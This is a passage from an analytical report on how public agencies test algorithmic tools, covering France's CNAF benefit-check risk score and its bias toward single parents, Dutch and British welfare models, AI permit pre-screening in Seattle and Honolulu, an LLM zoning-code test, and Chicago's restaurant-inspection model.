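share of correct claims checked = *c*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *b*)

Comparing only precision would miss this gap, and counting only checks would not show whether single parents make more mistakes. Auditors need precision, the number of checks and each group's base rate of mistakes, which an agency can learn only by checking some claims at random. The same arithmetic would not work for discretionary permits, but it would work for choosing which licensed premises to inspect, because an inspector can establish whether there is a breach.

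### What the French score predicts

France's family-benefits agency, CNAF, pays 13.8 million households through 101 local offices. The fullest description of the score it uses to select households for checks is CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), which covers the version in use since January 2026. The score estimates the chance that a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. Staff who open a file also correct underpayments, but the score does not predict them.

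CNAF fitted the formula to 12,000 files that it had drawn at random and checked in 2022 and 2023. In 18 percent of them, inspectors found an overpayment that met the definition. The method is logistic regression, which starts from the odds for a reference household and multiplies them by a factor for each relevant detail. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not.)

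For example, a single mother on a low wage might receive between €200 and €1,400 a month in benefits, which multiplies her odds of a large overpayment by 1.5. If more than €250 of that is the activity bonus, a top-up for low earners, her odds are multiplied by another 2.7. Her quarterly income declarations multiply them by 1.9 and her wage band by 1.1, so her odds are about 8.5 times those of the reference household. A couple who both work, earn more than twice the minimum wage and receive under €200 a month get factors of 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.4 combined. If the reference household had a 5 percent chance of a large overpayment, the single mother's chance would be about 31 percent and the couple's about 2 percent.

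CNAF excluded sex, single parenthood, nationality, address, earlier checks, and behaviour such as logging in to the website from the model's inputs. It kept a sensitive detail only if the benefit rules explained its link to overpayments. For example, having a child over 19 raises the odds of an overpayment because the child may start earning and several family benefits stop at about that age.

### The 2018 and 2026 versions

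The previous version, designed in 2018, ran from late 2019 until the end of 2025 and used patterns in data from October 2015 to March 2017. It did not account for reforms to the activity bonus in 2019 or to housing benefit in 2021. CNAF never released the code for this version, arguing that disclosure could help fraudsters, and the national commission on access to documents accepted the refusal. Critics therefore had to work from the 2010 and 2014 versions. According to *Mémoire en réplique*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's December 2025 brief for the organisations suing CNAF, the 2014 version counted emails and website visits and multiplied the odds by 1.85 for some people who had recently separated or lost a spouse.

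The new version uses two formulas because, since March 2025, quarterly declarations have come pre-filled with income figures from employers. A 17-variable formula covers the months before that change, and an 11-variable formula covers the months after it. CNAF weights each formula by the number of months it covers in the past two years, so the two counted about equally in March 2026, and only the newer one will remain from March 2027.

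One input to the newer formula is troubling. The formula multiplies the odds by 2.9 if a claimant has twice corrected the pre-filled income downwards, by more than €150 a month on average, and no specialist has verified the corrections. CNAF told its ethics committee that such corrections are rare and usually wrong. But it estimated the factor from files that predate pre-filled forms, apparently by comparing what people had declared with what employers had reported. People who leave a payslip off a blank form may differ from people who correct a wrong pre-filled figure. The reform let claimants correct the figures as a safeguard, but these corrections make a check more likely.

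CNAF published the code of the new version on 15 January 2026. In *Mémoire en observations*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh used it to list inputs he considers directly discriminatory. One is the factor of 1.9 for maintenance payments, which separated parents receive for their children. But that factor is the same whether or not the claimant receives any, and in practice it marks people who have to file quarterly declarations. His objection to the factors for receiving income support is stronger, because the poorest households get that benefit.

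Anyone with the code can calculate a household's score, but working out how often a high score is right also requires the results of the checks. CNAF has not published those results for the score.

### From a high score to a check

CNAF scores every household every month, and each local office gives its inspectors a list of households ranked by score, highest first. Inspectors can skip files, for instance to plan a sensible route for home visits. They must also leave at least 24 months between two checks of this kind on the same household. Until March 2026 the minimum was 12 or 18 months.

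During the litigation CNAF disclosed how many households had a check within a year of receiving a given score:

| Score | Checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

CNAF cites the 37 percent of top-scoring households that were not checked as evidence that people decide whom to check, while its opponents cite the rising percentages as evidence that the score decides. The figures are consistent with both accounts because they do not separate files that inspectors considered and rejected from files they could not select because of a recent check. CNAF's working group minutes, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), record that inspectors check almost all households with scores in the top 1 percent, so the score largely determines who is checked in at least that group.

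CNAF often stresses that few checks begin with the score. Its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) gives the share as less than 1 percent of 31.5 million checks in 2024. That figure is accurate but not very informative, because 92 percent of those checks were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data. According to CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), an automatic check corrected €16 on average in 2025, compared with €470 for a check of documents and €5,730 for an on-site check.

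The score selected 166,000 checks in 2024, including 46 percent of on-site checks. During a home visit, an inspector can go through a claimant's papers and question the neighbours. The claimants' lawyer cites testimony about an inspector counting toothbrushes, presumably to see whether a partner lived there.

### Who the French score selects

In October 2025 CNAF's statisticians gave the ethics committee a study of who receives high scores. The claimants obtained it and quoted it at length in their December brief. The study covers every household that received benefits in 2024, so sampling error is not a concern. The last column below is calculated from the study's percentages.

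| Type of household | Share of all households | Share of checks selected by the score, 2024 | Likelihood of such a check, relative to all other households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives income support (RSA) | 13% | 51% | 7 times |
| Single parent | 16% | 49% | 5 times |
| Receives three or more benefits | 19% | 54% | 5 times |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 23% | 3.4 times |
| Receives the activity bonus | 33% | 56% | 2.6 times |
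| Receives the allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.9% | 2 times |
| Two French adults | 29% | 17% | Half |

Single parents make more mistakes than other claimants, or at least inspectors find more. The random checks found a large overpayment in 31 percent of single parents' files, compared with 18 percent overall, which implies about 15.5 percent for everyone else. Single parents were about twice as likely to have been overpaid but five times as likely to be selected for a check. They account for 27 percent of large overpayments and 49 percent of those selected.

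The gap arises largely because inspectors start with the highest scores. People with several risk factors cluster there, so a moderate difference in average risk becomes a large one. If the score was equally precise for both groups, single parents with correct payments were about six times as likely to be checked as other households with correct payments.

Some gap would remain even with a better score. If a score is equally precise for two groups and finds the same share of overpayments in each, correct claimants in the group where overpayments are more common must be checked at a higher rate. For French single parents, the ratio of the two rates would be about 2.4. CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025) records one ethics committee member's observation that an algorithm cannot satisfy every standard of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose. CNAF has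 not published precision by group, so outsiders cannot tell how far the real ratio is from 2.4.

The new version of CNAF's model changes little. Single parents made up 43 percent of the top 5 percent of scores under the 2018 version, compared with 43 percent under the first of the two new formulas and 40 percent under the second. Foreign nationals remain over-represented although CNAF removed nationality from the start, which is unsurprising because income, type of benefit and family circumstances differ between nationalities.

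### What the ethics committee asked, and CNAF's defence

The ethics committee first met in March 2025. Its members include CNAF managers, outside experts, and representatives of associations, two of which are also suing the agency. Several members asked why the score targets only overpayments, when errors also cause underpayments. CNAF replied that 90 percent of underpayments are corrected within two years without a check, compared with 40 percent of overpayments. This justifies directing more checks at overpayments, but there is still no tool to identify households that have been underpaid for a year.

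The working group also asked what would happen if the threshold were €1,000 instead of €600. CNAF answered that it would have to rebuild the model to find out, and that this would take a disproportionate amount of work. The threshold, one of the most consequential choices in the design, therefore remains largely untested. Because of inflation, €600 is worth less than it was in 2018, so the new version covers errors that are smaller in real terms.

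CNAF plans to use the score for more checks as pre-filled forms make other checks unnecessary. The working group expected this to dilute the effect on single parents. It estimated that they would receive about half of the checks if CNAF made 138,000, enough to cover 1 percent of households, and 40 to 43 percent if it made 690,000. The number of single parents checked would still rise from about 69,000 to at least 276,000.

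CNAF's strongest argument is that it trained the score on random checks, so past inspectors' prejudices about whom to investigate did not shape it. It also argues that means-tested benefits produce most errors, so any sensible selection will reach poorer households, and that its score targets households with no income less than a random draw would, because they have little to misreport. These arguments explain why the score selects poor families, but they do not show that inspectors need to check single parents five times as often as others. The rights ombudsman concluded in October 2025 that CNAF had not given enough information to prove that need.

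In January 2026 CNAF told the court that its own statisticians' study was neither reliable nor significant. It is hard to see why. The study gives figures for the checks that took place as well as for the top 5 percent of scores, a group that could be criticised for including many households that nobody checks.

CNAF says that in tests between April and July 2025 the new version found more large overpayments per file, and larger sums, than the old one. The published minutes give no figures. CNAF has promised to compare the new version's results with a random draw and with a simple rule that picks the households receiving the most money. The second comparison could matter more, because a simple rule that performed nearly as well would be much easier to explain to claimants.

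### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Outside auditors rarely have as much information as they now have in France. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems that public bodies use. In her own audit of job matching in Barcelona, the supplier withheld its matching method from both the city and the auditors.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. The city stopped after its own court of audit warned of bias. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine *Wired* later obtained the model and its training data, tested it and published the results in 2023. The model had 315 inputs, including sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of recipients.

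Because they had the model itself, the reporters could invent a person, change one detail and see how this affected the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score. This method gives clear evidence of how a model treats a characteristic, but it does not show whether people with that characteristic make more errors. Changing one detail at a time can also produce combinations that hardly exist in real life.

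Amsterdam knew about Rotterdam's failure and tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, to select new welfare applications for investigation. The model used 15 characteristics and excluded sex, age and nationality. The city consulted experts and welfare recipients, tested the model for bias, and let *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* examine it. They published their account in 2025.

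The first version of the model, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers corrected this by reweighting, making some past cases count more than others during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data contain 400 foreign applicants, 200 of them with an error, and 600 Dutch applicants, 180 with an error. The overall error rate is 38 percent. Counting each foreign applicant with an error as 0.76 of a case and each one without as 1.24 lowers the foreign rate from 50 to 38 percent. Counting each Dutch applicant with an error as 1.27 and each one without as 0.89 raises the Dutch rate from 30 to 38 percent.

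Correcting Smart Check for bias seemed to work on the old data. Amsterdam then piloted it in 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications, and bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants and women more likely to be wrongly flagged. Smart Check was also no better than caseworkers at choosing files to check, and the city abandoned it.

A model reweighted to reduce bias may still appear biased in a pilot for several reasons. Reweighting makes two groups look equally risky among people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, but new applicants are a different population, and the correction may overshoot for them. Correcting for nationality also doesn't ensure that men and women are treated equally. Finally, bias is hard to measure in small samples. If a pilot flagged 200 people in each of two groups and about half the flags were wrong, a gap of up to 10 percentage points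 could easily be due to chance.

The pilot was still the best part of Amsterdam's project. The corrected model would have passed a test on past files, and without the pilot the city would have put it into regular use.

### Universal Credit advances

DWP, the British benefits department, audited its model for Universal Credit advances in February 2024. Its analysts compared how often the model referred people from different groups for checks and how often those referrals turned out to be justified. They found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The campaign group Public Law Project obtained a redacted copy of the audit later that year.

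DWP removed the details that would show which age groups or nationalities fared worse and by how much. With many thousands of requests for advances, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so without those details a reader cannot tell whether the model is slightly uneven or badly unfair. DWP concluded that there was no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because an official examines every referred request. That review may prevent a wrongful refusal, but it delays payment to people who asked for an advance because they could not wait.

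Auditors can sometimes find signs of bias even when an agency cannot fully test its model for a characteristic, as DWP could not for anything but age. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a score that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 to find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The agency did not record ethnic background, so the auditors used software that groups similar students and looks for groups that the score treats unusually. In data on more than 250,000 students, they found a disparity between students with a non-European migration background and students of Dutch origin, which national statistics had already shown. The auditors' simulations also showed that the method can suggest bias where none exists, so a person has to judge each result.

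| System | Who tested it | What they could use | What they could not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| French family benefits | The agency, then its critics | All scores and random checks; code since 2026 | Precision by group |
| Rotterdam welfare | Journalists | Model and training data | Errors among people the city never investigated |
| Amsterdam Smart Check | The city, with journalists observing | Model, past cases and a live pilot | Small differences between groups |
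| Universal Credit advances | The department | Referrals and their results | Most protected characteristics, fully |

### Outcomes known only for people who were checked

An agency finds out whether a claim was correct only if somebody checks it. Suppose 5 percent of claims contain errors in each of two districts. In the north, staff check files at random and find errors in 5 percent of them. In the south, they check a file only after a tip-off and find errors in 40 percent. A model trained on the checked files will rate southerners as eight times as risky. If staff then use it to choose files, they will check more southerners and find more errors there, which will seem to confirm the model. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both trained their models on past investigations, which exposed them to this problem.

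Testing a model on the same kind of data does not reveal the fault. An auditor can measure precision by checking only the flagged files, but would also need to check files that nobody has opened to measure the share of all overpayments that the model misses.

CNAF trains its model on random checks and keeps the formula fixed for several years, which largely prevents its own selections from feeding back into the model. But even random checks record only the errors that inspectors find. Wages appear in employers' records, but cash income or an undeclared partner may leave no trace, so the model is trained to predict errors that are easy to prove.

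Designers can make the problem worse when they choose what to predict. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit in 2019 and 2020 of a Latin American government's model meant to identify children whose rights were at risk. The auditors tested five possible targets and found that the designers had chosen to predict whether a child had entered a protection programme that separated them from their family, because the model could predict this best. Many abused or neglected children never enter such a programme, because it has no place for them, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model could therefore have predicted its target very accurately and still overlooked these children. The international institution that had funded the system gave the auditors unusually wide access, but the report they delivered in March 2020 has never been published.

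### Errors presented as fraud

Most people who are overpaid have not committed fraud, which requires intent. In 2021, French inspectors found overpayments in 740,000 of about 4 million checks and classed 43,000 of these overpayments, about 6 percent, as fraud, according to a government answer in the National Assembly. Of the checks that the score selected in 2024, 7 percent led to a finding of fraud.

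The data used to train the French score record whether a payment was wrong, not whether the claimant lied. CNAF explains this clearly in its technical note, but it devotes a chapter to the score in its annual publication on fighting fraud, and it cited the risk of fraud when it withheld the old code. Officials in other countries also describe models that find mistakes as tools for fighting fraud.

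A 2016 study for CNAF by the sociologist Vincent Dubois, which the claimants cite, found that inspectors tended to treat selection by the score as a presumption of fraud. A staff member said colleagues reasoned that if they had been sent to a household, there must be something to find. An inspector who presumes fraud may read a muddled declaration as a lie, and the resulting fraud finding will then look like evidence that the score detects fraud.

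### The case for random checks

Choosing every check at random would give each household the same chance of selection, so nobody could complain that a model had singled them out. According to the minutes of CNAF's working group, the Council of Europe has discouraged models of this kind since 2017. The group's members thought the agency could hardly avoid a debate about random selection. The claimants' lawyer proposes random selection as an alternative, along with checks on fraud patterns that human investigators have identified.

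In the invented agency at the start of this section, random selection finds 500 fewer overpayments than the score does. If a check costs €150 and the average overpayment is €1,000, the 2,000 checks cost €300,000 either way, but random checks recover €100,000 and the score's checks recover €600,000. Random selection also means examining 500 more correct claims, although it spreads them evenly across claimants. The difference in money recovered is smaller where errors are common. At the French base rate of 18 percent, 2,000 random checks would find about 360 large overpayments, and a score would have less room to improve on that.

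Agencies can get much of the benefit by choosing some claimants for checks at random. If the invented agency made 200 of its 2,000 checks random, it would find about 550 overpayments instead of 600, but it would learn its base rate and could see what the score misses. However, 200 checks would measure a base rate of 5 percent only to within about 3 points, and only about 40 of them would fall on single parents, too few to draw conclusions about that group. A small agency would have to pool several years' results. CNAF's 6,000 random checks a year measure the overall French rate to within about 1 point and the rate for single parents to within about 3, enough to show that the two rates differ.

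Agencies can also prevent errors, which spares claimants the check. A year after France introduced pre-filled income declarations, claimants were accepting 96 percent of them unchanged. In CNAF's random checks, 6 percent of households whose affairs a professional guardian manages had a large overpayment, a third of the overall rate. CNAF attributes this to the help they get with their declarations, but these households differ from others in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. Members of the ethics committee asked CNAF to compare a prevention campaign with targeted checks, and the agency replied that it was still analysing what causes the errors.

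## Tests of software for zoning, building permits and licences

Permit software is easier to test than a fraud score. City staff review every application anyway and can compare the software's findings with their own, while an agency that uses a fraud score rarely learns about mistakes in the files nobody checked. Few cities have published such a comparison. *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the American Planning Association has identified more than 70 uses of AI in state and local planning, 13 of them for zoning and development. The cities' announcements usually describe the time they expect to save and leave out the errors, with Seattle the main exception.

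### How Seattle tested CivCheck

An application to build a small home in Seattle first goes through intake screening, where staff check that it has all its documents and that they are complete. Several teams then check the design against the land-use and building codes in plan review. Staff can send the application back at either stage, and each round takes about a month. A typical application for a townhouse, single-family home or backyard cottage needs 2.6 rounds at intake and 3.7 in plan review.

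CivCheck is a program that applicants would run before submitting anything. AI reads the drawings and forms and turns them into structured data, such as the height of the building and the width of the side yard. Fixed rules then check those data. The program can fail if the AI misreads a drawing or if a rule misstates the code. Some Seattle reviewers complained that CivCheck did not recognise text inside images.

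The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, published in June 2026, describes a test that ran from March to October 2025. CivCheck's employees, rather than applicants, loaded real applications into the program, and city staff compared the results with their own reviews. For intake, they used 34 checks and 29 applications that staff had recently finished screening. For plan review, they used 67 checks and 57 applications. Twenty of those 67 checks were on zoning, and most of the others were on fire safety, room sizes, stairs and exits.

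### What the software caught at intake

The city's headline figure is that CivCheck caught 87 percent of the faults at intake. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for sending the 29 applications back:

| Faults recorded by staff | Number |
|---|---|
| CivCheck also found them | 48 |
| CivCheck had a rule for them but missed them | 7 |
| CivCheck had no rule for them | 35 |
| Total | 90 |

The 87 percent is 48 out of the 55 faults the software had rules for. Measured against all 90 faults, it caught 53 percent. The second figure matters more to applicants, because staff send an application back for any fault, whether or not the software had a rule for it. In the City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?*, officials acknowledge that coverage matters as much as accuracy. An applicant who fixes some faults but not all may go through as many rounds of review as before.

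The 87 percent is based on only 55 faults, so chance alone could move it by about 9 percentage points in either direction. The city and the company had chosen checks they thought software could handle, so the software is unlikely to be as accurate on the other 35 faults without more work. Some of that work falls to the city, whose staff found it hard to define which projects needed which documents.

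### What 92 percent agreement means

For plan review, the city reports that the software and the reviewers agreed on 91.7 percent of checks. In 6.4 percent, CivCheck passed a design that a reviewer sent back, and in 1.9 percent it flagged one that the reviewer passed. The city calls the first group "false positives" and the second "false negatives" because it counts a pass as the positive result, which is the reverse of how these terms are used for fraud scores.

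The three percentages add up to 100, so each is a share of all 1,262 checks. That makes about 81 missed corrections and 24 needless flags. It does not mean that the software caught 94 percent of violations, because most checks involve no violation. If *v* is the share of checks on which the design really broke a rule, then

share of violations missed = 0.064 / *v*

If 15 percent of the checks were violations, there were about 189 violations, and CivCheck missed 43 percent of them. A program that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers 85 percent of the time.

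The city does not give the true share, but an appendix on common errors allows a rough estimate. Its percentages imply samples of 12 applications for zoning and 18 for the structural and safety rules. Reviewers asked for 53 corrections in the zoning sample and 66 in the other, or about 4.4 and 3.7 per application. The software made about 22 checks per application, so violations were about 18 percent of the checks if a typical application went through only one of the two reviews during the test, and about 36.5 percent if it went through both. On those figures, CivCheck missed an estimated 18 to 35 percent of violations. That is better than 43 percent but still a lot, considering that smoke and carbon monoxide alarms were among the most common corrections. The city has not said which kinds of violation the software missed.

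Another figure in the pilot report is weaker because it counts silence as agreement. Reviewers commented on 86 checks, and the city assumed they agreed with the results of the other 1,176. But the comparison with the reviewers' final decisions implies about 105 disagreements. If both figures cover the same checks, reviewers said nothing about at least 19 results that contradicted their own decisions. Staff who are busy or find a program clunky, as several reviewers did, will often not report its mistakes. A city that judges its software by the number of staff complaints will overestimate its accuracy.

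The test was well designed in that reviewers did their normal review before looking at CivCheck's results, so the software had less chance to influence them. However, the company adjusted its rules during the test to match the reviewers' interpretations, and the city did not then try the final version on a fresh set of applications.

### Where the 46 days come from

The city's summary mentions a possible 46-day reduction in intake time. Nobody measured this, because no applicant used the program. Analysts took past applications and calculated how long they would have taken under two sets of assumptions:

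| | Actual | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days to pass intake | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Average rounds at intake | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Median days to pass plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |

For intake, scenario A uses the 34 checks in the test and saves about 25 days. Scenario B assumes that software can perform every intake check and that applicants fix everything before submitting. Under those assumptions every application passes in one round, which gives the 46-day figure. To achieve this, CivCheck would have to catch the 35 faults it had no rule for as well as the 7 it missed. The 25-day saving also depends on applicants fixing every fault that CivCheck shows them.

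The press has already reported the projections without their conditions. Sequeira writes that CivCheck "showed" a reduction of about 50 percent in intake time, a figure that appears to come from scenario A.

The projected saving in plan review is smaller because about six teams work on each application at once. If zoning review takes 20 days, drainage 30 and structural 45, the applicant still waits 45 days even when software halves the zoning review. Scenario A assumes one fewer zoning review and one fewer structural review, which would save 15 days out of 161. Scenario B assumes one fewer round for every team, although the pilot tested checks for only two kinds of review.

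Shorter waits would still be worth having. Sequeira cites an August 2026 paper in the *Journal of Urban Economics* that estimated that cutting approval times for apartment buildings in Los Angeles by 25 percent could have raised the rate of housing production by almost 24 percent. The Seattle test covered only small homes, and plan review would fall by 9 percent in its more cautious scenario.

Seattle's recommendation is more cautious than its headline numbers might suggest. The city proposes a voluntary live pilot that would only check whether applications are complete, after which they would go through the normal review. In June 2026 it was still looking for money and staff to run the pilot.

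### Four surveys that staff waived

CivCheck flagged four of the 29 applications for lacking a topographic survey, which maps the heights and slopes of the ground. The rules would normally require a survey in each case, but the official at intake had waived it. One application was for a house on a site with steep slopes, but the work was confined to an existing basement. The official consulted the city's geotechnical team, which agreed that the slopes didn't matter.

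It is debatable whether these were errors by the software, since it applied the written rule correctly. The city suggests further tuning, and a programmer could add an exception for work inside an existing basement. That would deal with one of the four cases, but the next unusual case will probably involve something nobody thought to write down. The city also suggests letting applications go forward if they pass most of the checks. This is more promising, because the unusual cases would reach an official who can waive a requirement.

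If applicants had to clear every flag first, the homeowner with the basement would have paid for a survey she did not need, and no official would have known. It would also be hard to tell afterwards that officials had lost discretion, because the file would just contain a survey.

City staff interviewed 20 people about the idea, mostly architects, developers and others who deal with permits regularly, and showed them a prototype without the AI running. Many raised this problem without having heard of the four surveys. One architect's only concern was whether a person would be available to override the program in unusual cases. Another expected it to report that it could not find something in plans that obviously complied. Nearly all interviewees wanted its use to be optional.

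Their answers also show that waivers favour applicants who know to ask for them. An experienced architect does, but somebody building a first garage may not. Software that listed the requirements together with the usual grounds for a waiver would help a first-time builder more than a stricter check would.

### Honolulu's 19 permits

Honolulu went further than Seattle, launching CivCheck for residential projects in December 2025 and making it compulsory for most of them on 1 September 2026. *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*, from Honolulu's Department of Planning and Permitting, gives the figures behind this decision. Applications that had gone through the software needed 7.7 corrections on average, compared with 23.5 for others. They took 32.5 days instead of 73 and went through 1.4 rounds of review instead of 3.4.

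According to a footnote, these averages compare 19 permits with 17. CivCheck was optional at the time, and the people who chose it were probably better organised or keener to finish than the rest. The two groups may also have had different mixes of new houses and small alterations. The difference in corrections is large enough that the software probably helped, but nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the 40 days is due to it.

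The city then made it harder to do a better comparison. Under the Priority Review scheme, applications that used CivCheck moved ahead in the queue, so they would have been faster even if the software did nothing. Since September, the department has required CivCheck for eligible residential projects, so almost no comparable applications go without it. It could instead have required CivCheck for a randomly chosen half of eligible projects for six months and compared the two groups. Its announcement, *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*, calls CivCheck "a proven tool" and repeats the 40.5-day figure without the footnote.

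In August 2025 Honolulu replaced its permit system with one called HNL Build. The city approved only 809 permits in the first two months, compared with 2,463 in the same period a year earlier, according to Civil Beat's *Honolulu permit director blames delays in new system on growing pains* (2025). Waits later improved. The median wait from August to April was 2.5 months, about 40 percent less than a year before, according to Civil Beat's analysis of the permitting department's data.

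This analysis is independent of both the city and the vendor, which makes it the best evidence from Honolulu, but it is weak evidence about CivCheck's effect. The period it covers starts four months before CivCheck's launch, and only a little over 50 applications had used the software when the city announced Priority Review. The department received around 19,700 building permit applications in 2023, according to the State of Hawaii, so those 50 or so cannot have changed the citywide median much. If the median counts only issued permits, it also leaves out applicants who were still waiting.

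Faster code review can also move the delay elsewhere. Civil Beat has reported that as Honolulu's department sped up code review, applications began to wait at other stages, such as stormwater review. Seattle's analysts expected the same problem with their parallel teams.

Compulsory use changes the software's legal importance. The department rejects an eligible application that has not been through CivCheck, and applicants get the ID number they need only after completing the process successfully. If the program wrongly fails a sound design, the applicant may be unable to submit anything, and so may never receive a refusal that can be appealed. The restaurant owner in the Dutch-inspired case had a similar problem with her web page. The announcement describes no way to contest a failed check. It recommends that a design professional handle the submission, which will be an expense for homeowners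 who might have managed alone. Seattle had hoped that such software would make permits easier to get for inexperienced people.

### Claims from other cities

After a three-month pilot, Austin became the first American city to sign a contract for eCheck, a similar program from the Australian company Archistar. The city announced that eCheck would improve efficiency, accuracy, transparency and speed, and Archistar's founder said it would cut costs and significantly improve approval times. The announcement contains no results from the pilot. Los Angeles also adopted eCheck, initially to help people rebuild after the fires of January 2025. The launch publicity was about faster approvals. Sequeira lists Los Angeles among the cities with new tools but gives no results for it.

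| City | Published figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 48 of 90 intake faults found | City staff compared the software with their own reviews |
| Honolulu | 40.5 days saved per permit | City comparison of 19 volunteers' permits with 17 others |
| Louisville | "Avoidable" resubmissions cut by 50 percent or more | Mayor's spokesman, on early testing with a few builders |
| Denver | 37 percent accepted in the first round; target of 80 percent | City's figure from before the software |
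| Austin | None | Statements by the city and the vendor |

Denver agreed in March 2026 to pay about $4.6 million over five years for a plan-review platform. The city has committed itself to a target, which is useful because anyone can check it later, although it is not a result. The city should also track how many people abandon an application, since the acceptance rate would rise if the software discouraged people with difficult projects. Flor Alvidrez, the only council member to vote against the contract, doubted that AI could handle complex zoning codes and unusual sites.

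Pilots can also end without any published measure of accuracy. Students at Arizona State University worked with Scottsdale on a prototype that reads plans for swimming pools. The university's project page, *Building Permit Review*, describes the documents and the software in detail and quotes the city's plans to extend the tool to other permits, but does not report how often the prototype read a plan correctly.

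More cities will soon have to judge such claims. The US housing department is offering up to $3 million in grants for automated permit systems, and a new federal law provides $200 million a year for local efforts to speed up permits. Requiring grant recipients to publish results like Seattle's would cost little in comparison.

### Language models and Minneapolis's zoning code

CivCheck applies fixed rules written by people, whereas a chatbot that answers a homeowner's zoning question has to find and interpret the rule itself. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, tested this on Minneapolis's 467-page zoning code. Purohit and Axelrod explain in *Could Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models Help Make Local Zoning Codes* that local officials did not want to adopt unvetted tools, so they wrote questions about a city whose zoning their team knew well.

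Most of the test used retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the code into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. According to the documentation in the Urban Institute's *LLM Benchmarking*, the team tried six versions of the first step, combining two ways of converting text into numbers with three ways of splitting it. The models included a very small one from Meta, a larger one from Mistral and several from OpenAI.

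Chen (2026) summarises the results in *AI Checked Your Handrail Height in Seconds*. The models often gave authoritative-sounding answers that left out important provisions. When a question depended on several parts of the code, the search returned irrelevant passages along with relevant ones, and the models could not tell them apart. Giving the whole code to ChatGPT 5.1 did not help. More encouragingly, the models tended to flag uncertainty in their answers. The researchers thought the city would have to make its code easier for machines to search before better models would help much. Chen's article is second-hand and careless in places (it puts Florida 200 miles south of Minneapolis), so its general findings deserve more trust than its details.

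The test is also about a year old, and much stronger models have appeared since the team ran it in late 2025. The team's prediction about better models needs checking again, and the same questions would make a good test of a current model.

Earlier research gave a more favourable result on an easier task. *The Costs of Housing Regulation* (Bartik, Gupta and Milo, 2024) used language models to classify American zoning codes and reached 96 percent accuracy on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a town allows a certain type of housing. Its estimates of minimum lot sizes had a correlation of 0.9 with the true figures. These results are very good for comparing thousands of towns, because scattered errors matter little to a national average, but they are less reassuring for someone who wants to build on a particular plot. If her project depends on ten such questions and the errors are independent,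 the chance that all ten answers are right is 0.96^10, or about 66 percent. Gupta also wrote in *Measuring Housing Regulations at Scale*, published in the Arpitrage newsletter, that models are less accurate when they have to find the answer in a long municipal document.

Chen concludes that AI can check building codes, which are full of measurements, but not zoning codes, which rely on phrases like "compatible with the character of the surrounding neighborhood". The difference between measurement and judgement matters, but both kinds of code involve both. Twenty of Seattle's 67 checks were zoning rules on things like building height, yards and parking spaces. Some building-code questions need an engineer's judgement, and Seattle's structural reviewers were more sceptical of the software than their colleagues.

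### Choosing which premises to inspect

Authorities also use software after issuing a licence, to decide which premises to inspect first. Chicago's health department has a few dozen inspectors for about 15,000 food businesses. In 2015 it began using a model to predict which businesses were most likely to have a critical violation, the kind most likely to make customers ill. The model's inputs included earlier violations, the time since the last inspection, nearby burglaries and the weather.

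The city evaluated the model on inspections from September and October 2014. Inspectors had found 55 percent of the critical violations in the first half of that period. In a simulation, visiting the same businesses in the model's order would have found 69 percent in the first half, and each violation about a week earlier on average. The simulation assumed that a violation found on one date would have been there on another. This assumption is reasonable for a broken refrigerator but much less so for food left out on a warm afternoon.

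Using code and data that Chicago had published, Singh, Shah and colleagues examined the city's food inspection model in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2022). One input was which inspector would make the visit, because some inspectors record critical violations far more often than others. If a strict inspector records critical violations in 30 percent of visits and a lenient one in 10 percent, the model will move the strict inspector's restaurants up the list even if their kitchens are no dirtier. Singh and colleagues found that the model treated inspections unequally for this reason, and that some parts of the city benefited more than others. Random inspections would not remove this problem, because the inspector's habits would still affect the record. A city would have to send two inspectors to the same kitchens occasionally and compare their findings.

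Researchers had reported that Yelp reviews could identify unhygienic restaurants in the Seattle area. *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) showed that this result came from a sample of 612 inspections with extremely good or bad scores, out of roughly 13,000. When Altenburger and Ho used all the inspections, the reviews added no significant information beyond a restaurant's inspection history.

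Ranking high on Chicago's list harms a restaurant much less than being flagged for welfare fraud harms a person. Health inspectors eventually visit every restaurant, so the model mostly changes the date, and a visit doesn't interrupt the business's income unless the inspector finds something serious. A bad model mainly harms the customers of dirty restaurants that it ranks near the bottom of the list.

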